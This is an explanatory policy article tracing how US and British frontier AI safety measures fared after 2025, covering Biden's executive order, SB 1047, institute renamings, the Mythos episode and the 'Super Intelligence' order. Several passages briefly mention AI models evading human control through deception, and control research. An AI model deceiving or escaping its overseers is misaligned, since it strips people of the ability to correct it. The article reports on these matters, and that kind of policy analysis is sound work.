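# Which frontier AI safety measures survived the turn to competitiveness

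## The measures of 2023 and 2024 and the change of course in 2025

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2023 and 2024, the United States, Britain and other governments began to introduce measures against severe harm that such models might cause. From January 2025, a new US administration recast AI policy as a race for technological leadership, above all against China, and treated much of the earlier approach as an obstacle. Some of the measures ended immediately, and others continued under new names. How much of their substance survived is still disputed.

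AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether caused by misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI security, as governments now use the phrase, is narrower and means defending against hostile uses of AI and protecting AI systems from theft or attack. The two overlap heavily, and both include testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Tests of whether a model would deceive its supervisors belong more clearly to safety.

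### The risks behind the early measures

The most useful official account of these risks is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30. The order applied to models with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that determine a model's output) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

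The text gives three examples: a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically discover and exploit software flaws against many targets, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards against these uses. This was sensible, since anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights (its parameters) may be able to remove the safeguards.

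The order also covered subjects far beyond these dangers: civil rights, privacy, competition, immigration and the treatment of workers. Its fate alone is therefore a poor guide to what officials thought about severe risks.

### What existed at the end of 2024

The order mainly required developers to report to the government. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company building or intending to build a dual-use foundation model. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights from theft. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons,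 software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

Nobody can tell a model's abilities from its design, so the reporting duty used computation as a provisional trigger. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main training threshold in about eleven and a half days. The Commerce Department could revise all these figures.

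This was a duty to inform. A company that had reported did not need permission to release its model, and it did not have to withhold the model if test results were bad.

Developers cooperated with the testing institutes voluntarily. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States set up an institute of the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Both have since been renamed. Their distinctive work was pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for the public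 to see the tests.

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The companies promised to assess severe risks, act to reduce them and publish a safety framework, a document explaining which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model shows them.

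Biosecurity had a stronger measure. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and synthesis screening means checking those orders and the customers behind them for signs of dangerous use. Most suppliers had committed to screening through an industry consortium, but CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that federal guidelines, which dated back to 2010, had never been binding. Biden's order directed federal funders of life-science research to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework, which the White House science office produced in 2024. A supplier's own attestation could serve as proof that it followed the framework.

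The Commerce Department had already been restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. These export controls were meant more to limit China's military and computing power than to prevent accidents or misuse in the United States, so it is debatable whether they count as a safety measure.

### The California bill that failed

The most demanding proposal of the period was a California bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, assess risks, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Developers would also have needed the ability to switch off models under their direct control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin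 Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). CSIS judges that this shutdown provision went well beyond anything negotiators of the European Union's AI Act had considered. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) describes strong opposition from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, to the bill, which would have made developers liable in some form for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

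Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, he questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and training computation rather than its actual risks. He warned that a law covering only the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized systems might also be dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of where it was used.

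The objection about size is fair, and it applies equally to the computation threshold in Biden's order. The objection about setting seems weaker for the harms the bill named, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can do so from an ordinary chat window. People also disagreed about how heavy the duties were. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

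When Newsom issued the veto, he also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, so California was still considering the subject. But at the end of 2024, no US state had such duties in force.

### The turn

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda rescinded that day, according to Trump's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), published in the Federal Register. NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* now consists of one sentence recording that the order was issued and later rescinded.

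With the rescission, the reporting duty lost its basis, but work that agencies had already begun did not automatically stop. NIST still had its institute. The 2024 screening framework also remained, and a later Trump order called for revising or replacing it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan and continued American dominance in AI. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, although the first meeting in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI Safety Summit. Vance (2025) said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In his view, "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned that excessive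 regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that governments should ask who would benefit from the safety rules a dominant company requests.

Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, interpreted Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to a Reuters report cited by Deseret News (2025).

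Two other passages fit that account less well. Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities, which is AI security under any definition. Near the end, he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window," but added that "focus matters." One closing line in a speech with the opposite emphasis is weak evidence, but the policy document that followed in July had the same mixture, with considerably more detail on security.

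That document was the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its opening sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its first recommendations are about removing red tape. It calls for agencies to look for federal rules that slow AI down and to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding AI funding. It also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. The plan is a very clear example of competitiveness framing, the presentation of AI policy chiefly as a matter of national economic and strategic advantage.

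Yet the introduction also commits the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and later pages assign some of that work. The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The White House named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These are close to the first two examples in Biden's definition, but that passage does not mention the third, a model that evades human control.

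Control does come up elsewhere as a research problem. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as it appears in AGORA, includes a program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on AI control and interpretability (the study of why a model produces the output it does). The plan's stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

The plan went further on biosecurity than Biden had. It called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. The White House wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which the 2023 order had allowed as proof. The plan also proposed tighter enforcement of chip controls and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

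Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. CSIS regards the plan's evaluation and research goals as continuations of earlier US policy, but adds that few details have emerged on how the administration means to carry them out. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on frontier evaluations but said the plan's value would depend on what agencies did next. That seems right, because the plan is good evidence that evaluation and biosecurity kept a place in official policy but does little to show that anyone was doing the work.

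### Five questions for judging survival

A measure can lose its staff but keep its name, or continue as before under a new one. Five questions help distinguish these cases.

1. Does anyone still do the work? For a testing body this means actual tests of current models, and for a screening rule it means actual checks on orders.
2. Must anyone comply? The baseline here is lower than talk of a dismantled regime might suggest. At the end of 2024 the firm obligations fell on companies with very large training runs, on federally funded laboratories and on chip exporters. The testing agreements and the Seoul commitments were voluntary, and SB 1047 was dead.
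3. Which risks does the measure cover? A program that tests for cyber and weapons risks but ignores loss of control has survived in part, even if it runs more tests than before.
4. Who staffs it, and who pays? Assigning a task is cheap. Biden's order itself told the Energy Department to build its testing tools only as far as available appropriations allowed.
5. Can outsiders check the results? Where they cannot, the public has only the word of the government or the developer that the work was any good.

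The answers can differ for the same measure. Under NIST's 2024 agreements, the government got early access to important models, but the companies took part voluntarily and the public had no right to see the testers' findings. Such an arrangement could continue unchanged for years and rate well on the first question but poorly on the second and fifth.

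## Four accounts of what happened: lost, relabeled, relocated or revived

Close observers disagree about what became of these measures. Some say the United States lost its frontier safety policy in 2025. Others say that officials relabeled it, or that states and companies took it over. Still others accept that it lapsed but say it revived in spring 2026, when a new model alarmed the White House. Most writers hold more than one of these views. Each view rests on premises that readers can check and implies a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

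### Lost

The argument that safety measures were lost starts with mandatory reporting. The US government could require the largest developers to report on their models until January 2025, when Trump ended that requirement. Most of the remaining measures are voluntary, cover only one or two risks, or happen in secret. The voluntary ones are least effective with the developers who most need checking, because those developers can decline them.

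Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, made the argument as a supporter of the measures. Writing after Vance's speech in Paris, he called the methods of 2023 obsolete and said the trouble was more than a temporary setback. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, and they welcomed experts who explained the technology and its dangers together. By 2025 they had formed opinions and could easily look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety also had no party behind it. In Leicht's view, Republicans associated it with Democrats closely enough to retaliate against it, and Democrats cared too little to defend it.

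Critics of the industry reached a similar verdict. The AI Now Institute wrote that the headwinds against even baseline accountability for AI companies were "greater than ever", and recalled that the same companies had spent 2023 calling themselves pro-regulation. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, shows that the deregulation in the White House's proposed framework for federal AI legislation centers on frontier AI development. Five of the framework's seven parts call for new federal action on subjects such as child safety, AI-enabled fraud and energy infrastructure. The number of federal AI rules could therefore rise while the most capable models stayed free of them.

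The federal measures of 2026 did not satisfy everyone who held this view. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary channel for the government to examine models with advanced cyber abilities before wider release. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also complained that the order gave no clear guidance on what would happen after someone identified a threat. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the scaffolding for a workable regime but faulted Trump for leaving it voluntary.

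If the policy was lost, nobody outside the company would be able to require a test or stop a release when a dangerous model appears. The events of April 2026 fit that prediction. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and chose to offer it only to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision.

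The events of June don't fit well with the view that the policy was lost. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, and forced Anthropic to withdraw them, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Someone who holds that view can reply that the department was improvising with a trade power and had no published safety standard. That seems right, but the government was still able to stop a release, which went further than anything in Biden's reporting duty.

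### Lost, and welcome

Some people agree that Washington gave up its safety policy and welcome the change. The economist Tyler Cowen was early to announce the decline. In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he wrote that the movement had probably peaked in March 2023, when many prominent people signed a call to halt AI development for six months. He cited guidance from a Senate group led by the Democrat Chuck Schumer that emphasized federal support for AI research and keeping the American lead. Biden was still president and his reporting duty was in force, so competitiveness framing already had support in both parties before the official turn.

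David Sacks, a venture investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, gave a fuller argument in an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. He said they had depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he saw five American companies repeatedly overtaking each other with models of similar ability and different specialties. He concluded that power would stay dispersed, and that the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used safety as cover for censorship. He acknowledged that the race was dynamic and "this could change."

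This is a reasonable reply to one kind of catastrophe, but it hardly applies to misuse. If five companies sell a model that can break into a hospital's computers, competition between them doesn't protect the hospital. Mythos could therefore cause problems for Sacks's policy even without a rapid take-off.

By August 2026 Sacks was making a more practical objection, that a federal agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He said it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Sacks accuses of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei had argued that many of the rules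 Anthropic favored exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

Kahn sided with regulation. He noted that San Francisco's restaurants have to follow many rules and more than 3,000 of them still compete, and that some Chinese AI laws are stricter than American ones. Neither point fully answers the worry about queues. Restaurants are not in a technological race that they could lose by opening a month late, and the Chinese laws Kahn mentions concern data labeling and the marking of AI-generated content. His broader point, that competition and safety rules coexist in many industries, is stronger.

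The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May 2026 that voluntary testing by the government's center, CAISI, was already rigorous. It said developers could agree to share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, without a new law. The institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherited it. It is also predicting that cooperation will catch threats in time. That prediction would fail if an important developer refused to take part or released a model despite a serious finding.

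### Relabeled

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, spoke of "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carson based this on the renamed center's stated focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from both domestic and foreign models. The statement also traced NIST's work on frontier AI to the first Trump administration, which made the institute look less like a Biden creation.

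The argument depends on a guess about what the new officials disliked. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* made that guess explicit, saying that officials who spoke of deregulation were targeting "diversity rules, not engineering safety." If so, a new name would let them keep the engineering work without defending their predecessors' vocabulary. Tech Brew (2025) contacted AI safety groups that February and found some already recasting their cause in terms of competition with China, or in other terms that suited the administration's goals.

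If the relabeling account is right, the same agency should have kept testing the same kinds of models for the same dangers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the center kept evaluating models and that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued. However, officials had renegotiated those agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A long gap in testing would count heavily against the relabeling account, as would evidence that the center had stopped looking for whole classes of danger, such as models that evade human control.

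The officials' own words fit poorly with the relabeling account. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said of the change, as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* compares the institute's old mission of advancing the science of AI safety with its new one, to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Carson's statement is also weak evidence of continuity, because he made it when the change was new and his group campaigns for this kind of work. He added that lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority.

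Leicht doubted that advocates could save their program by renaming it. If a head of AI safety became head of AI security and brought Congress the same proposals, he wrote, lawmakers would notice, because "people aren't that stupid." He thought a new name could signal a new agenda but not substitute for one. Leicht was writing about lobbying, but his argument also bears on the agencies. If CAISI really carried on unchanged while officials who opposed safety work were watching, those officials either had never objected to that part of it or thought it too weak to bother with.

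### Relocated

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta argue for the relocation account in a study for CSIS. They compare nine frameworks, including bills from five states, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include four demands: developers should write a safety framework, publish it, assess severe risks and take measures to reduce them. California and New York have put versions of these demands into law through SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

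Caroli and Mehta call the process coevolution. States passed moderate laws that mirrored what leading companies already did, while more demanding bills failed. Many of the same people and companies took part in each round. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, after Newsom vetoed it, chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another working group on the code and co-wrote California's expert report. Most state bills still use the computation threshold from Biden's rescinded order. In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, brought the same core demands back to Washington.

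Some measures were dropped or weakened in the move to the states. None of the newer state bills in the study includes the shutdown provision from SB 1047, New York's legislators dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models, and most of the enacted laws leave outside evaluation optional. Caroli and Mehta describe the surviving measures as the minimum that all parties could accept. They also cite a rating by the group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for risk management. States can make a developer describe its tests, but they cannot take over some federal work because they have no classified knowledge of weapons to test against and no control over chip exports.

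In a second version of relocation, responsibility passes to companies alone. In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for a slower race. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Sacks answered that they should slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that the labs did not need Congress for that. This may well be an accurate description of who is now responsible. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and if all four competitors had trusted their own restraint, they would have had less reason to appeal publicly.

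The relocation account predicts that state laws and company frameworks will hold and that Congress will eventually copy them. It would be wrong if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, or if developers weakened their frameworks without consequence. Leicht thought that even comprehensive laws outside Washington would barely affect what developers did while developers had federal backing. Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed, worries more about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the idea "keeps coming back".

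### Revived

In May 2026 the journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that Trump was "quietly reviving a Biden-era idea his own officials once mocked". The idea was government review of powerful models before release, which the White House was reportedly discussing. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) generalized this, arguing that AI had crossed a threshold that no administration could safely ignore, even one committed to a hands-off approach.

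There is good evidence that officials' language changed. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process for releasing future models to the public once they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes him and also quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who called the shift a "180". Tech Brew reports that after Sacks left, his role passed to White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom observers consider more hands-on and more concerned with security.

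Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, read the June order in much the same way. Trump had rejected a draft in May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, and then signed a very similar text. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. In an analysis for the lobbying firm BGR, Cooksey said Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

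The revival account is only partly right that there was an earlier lapse. The reporting duty and official sympathy ended, but testing continued. By May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Newton also exaggerates the resemblance to Biden's policy when he says developers are again submitting models for review before release. Under Biden, developers had to report on their tests, but giving the government access to their models was voluntary.

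The account also predicts, more boldly, that oversight will grow with the danger, whatever officials believe. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute told GZERO Media that after Mythos the federal government would probably begin to mandate safety measures before release. The June order contained no such mandate. In September, Trump dismissed a new round of warnings as the work of "negative forces" and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules.

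The revival looks more like a response to one set of AI abilities than a change of belief. The Brennan Center (2026) interpreted the June order similarly, as an attempt to reconcile an anti-regulatory stance with security risks too serious to ignore.

### How far the accounts fit together

The accounts in which policy revived in 2026 or moved to the states both accept that Washington let something go. Only the relabeling account denies the loss, and its holders are mostly referring to one measure, the testing center. A person could consistently say that Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025, that Lutnick renamed a working institute in June, that California and New York then took up transparency, and that the White House returned to frontier models after Mythos. A CSIS study comes close to this combination. It treats the new names as a sign that safety had faded from official language,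 finds a consensus on safety frameworks in the states, and interprets the response to Mythos as the limit of the administration's deregulatory stance.

The accounts conflict when applied to the same measure. If testing continued under a new name, it did not need reviving. A state disclosure law either substitutes for the missing federal duty or leaves a gap. Evidence about dates, budgets and tests will settle some of these conflicts, but others come from disagreements about what ought to count as survival.

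### Where the accounts part

People disagree about whether a narrower scope is a loss. The June order identifies the models it covers by their cyber abilities alone, and Goldman describes the renewed effort as more concerned with immediate national security than with existential dangers. If officials dropped only work on fairness and misinformation, the defenses against severe harm have lost very little. But if they also stopped asking whether a model might escape human control, they have dropped one of the three dangers that Biden's order named. Whether that seems sensible depends on how remote someone considers the danger, and an audit of agencies can't settle a disagreement about the future of AI.

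Whether voluntary measures count depends partly on what "voluntary" means. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement. Yet two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, therefore calls the system "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it "a very productive process" after the wider release, and the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, who complained of "far too much confusion".

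Being voluntary is not enough reason to dismiss the current arrangements, since the testing agreements and the Seoul commitments of 2024 were voluntary too. Secrecy is a stronger objection. Anyone could read the thresholds in Biden's order, but the Trump administration has not published its 2026 framework. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A secret test may still catch a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

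There is also disagreement about whether the 2026 measures continue the old ones. Tech Brew observed in the spring that safety evaluations and reports on risky models were among the guardrails Trump had removed. CAISI's role also supports the case for continuity. But the director of the National Security Agency now makes the final decision on which models the June order covers, and the pressure on developers comes from export controls.

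Several critics think the new system goes well beyond the old one. Conner considers Biden's two main requirements for AI and cloud companies small by comparison. According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), AI executives who had backed deregulation told Politico that the new crackdown was worse than anything Biden proposed. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The most defensible answer is probably that testing continues an older program while control over releases is new.

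The last dispute is about whether any of this would outlast a change in political mood. Trump revoked Biden's order in one day, and he or a successor could drop the 2026 framework as quickly. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the system rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Even the testing center may be losing some of its distance from politics. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

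Statutes last longer, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by the summer of 2026. Basu thought that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029, although some Republicans had begun to shift their positions. The Senate candidate Mike Rogers, a Trump ally, said that Amodei's latest warning had convinced him "we must slow down development", and Senator John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

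## What the new names changed in the risks covered

In June 2025, the US institute's mission changed along with its name. The latest American renaming, in autumn 2026, left the testing body's tasks unchanged. Britain's renaming falls somewhere between the two.

### The sequence of names

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation UK AISI.

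The US AI Safety Institute almost kept the word "safety" in its name. In May 2025, officials were planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. One of Axios' sources had seen a draft press release that gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, however, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials seem to have dropped the word "safety" late, which makes it harder to argue that they had always found it unacceptable.

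The center now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name was in use by October 12, 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST has not updated the name everywhere, and its CAISSI page still links to a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model.

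### The "super intelligence" order

The third name came from President Trump's campaign against the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the campaign to the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word. He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his social media followers on alternatives in September 2026 and announced his choice to the United Nations General Assembly three days later.

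On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits, and not to acknowledge the older terms. The State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

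Trump's order changed what agencies call artificial intelligence but not what they have to do about its dangers. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the statute, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. That would include a spam filter. Existing legal definitions remain for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

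The new name may still make those dangers harder to discuss. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities, the kind that people worried about loss of control fear most. Federal officials now have one term for both that system and ordinary software such as spam filters. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, a ban that would cover most of the software industry under the order's definition.

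Giella reports that Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would reserve the new term for frontier models that meet or nearly meet the high standard it implies. Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy", but on December 4 he also said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

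The official website for the policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, frames it more purely as a matter of competitiveness. Its headline announces a race for Super Intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it."

### The American mission before and after

The more important change came in 2025. The table compares the institute's original aims with the mission NIST now publishes. The original aims come from a summary by the reference site Longterm Wiki and from 2024 remarks by Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

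| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI from June 2025, now CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Advance the science of AI safety by testing models | Measure and improve the security of AI systems |
| Guidance | Spread safety practices through guidelines and tools | Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Partners | Coordinate companies, academics, advocacy groups and government | Act as industry's main contact in government; work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
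| Model testing | Focus on reducing the risks of models | Test for "demonstrable risks" to national security |
| Foreign models | No separate aim | Assess rivals' models, their adoption and the state of international competition |
| Work abroad | Talk with allies about fair conditions for companies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards |

Much of what is in the left-hand column also appears in the right-hand one. The center still tests models, writes guidance and signs voluntary agreements with developers. But the purpose of its scientific work has shifted from safety to security, and its foreign policy has nearly reversed, because it used to work with allies on common conditions and now has a standing instruction to resist their rules.

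The word "safety" does not appear in the center's current mission text. "Security" appears four times as a separate word, including once in the name of the Department of Homeland Security. Counting words is a crude measure, since a body can work on safety without using the word, but it does show how thoroughly the text was edited for a center that had "Safety" in its name until its renaming was announced.

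By contrast, the 2026 version changes little except to replace "AI" with "SI". The only other change to the passage on guidelines, which SSTI reprinted in 2025, is the removal of a mention of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The list of risks is the same. The text still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump has ordered officials to call the Department of War.

The vocabulary had started to change about three months before Lutnick announced the institute's new name. The institute ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups, whose members signed cooperative research agreements with NIST. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had revised the agreement, dropping "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST now asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias" and to economic competitiveness.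 The revised agreement also left out earlier work on labeling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

### What Britain cut

The British institute began with a broader aim than the American one. Its founding document said it should "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI and listed four areas for evaluation: dangerous uses, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

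When Kyle renamed the institute, the government emphasized the risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nonetheless said the institute's work would not change.

He was largely right about the most severe risks. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI systems to their intended goals. A system can depart from those goals without any attacker being involved, so this is safety work in the narrowest sense. The British case shows that adding "security" to an institute's name doesn't by itself remove loss of control from its agenda.

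### Weapons and cyberattacks

The risks covered still included misuse of AI for weapons and hacking after every change of name. CAISI's 2025 list of demonstrable risks named "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The list does not name radiological or nuclear weapons, which Biden's order did. That is weak evidence that the center dropped them, because the words "such as" leave the list open and the center's mission covers only unclassified evaluations, which are poorly suited to work involving nuclear secrets.

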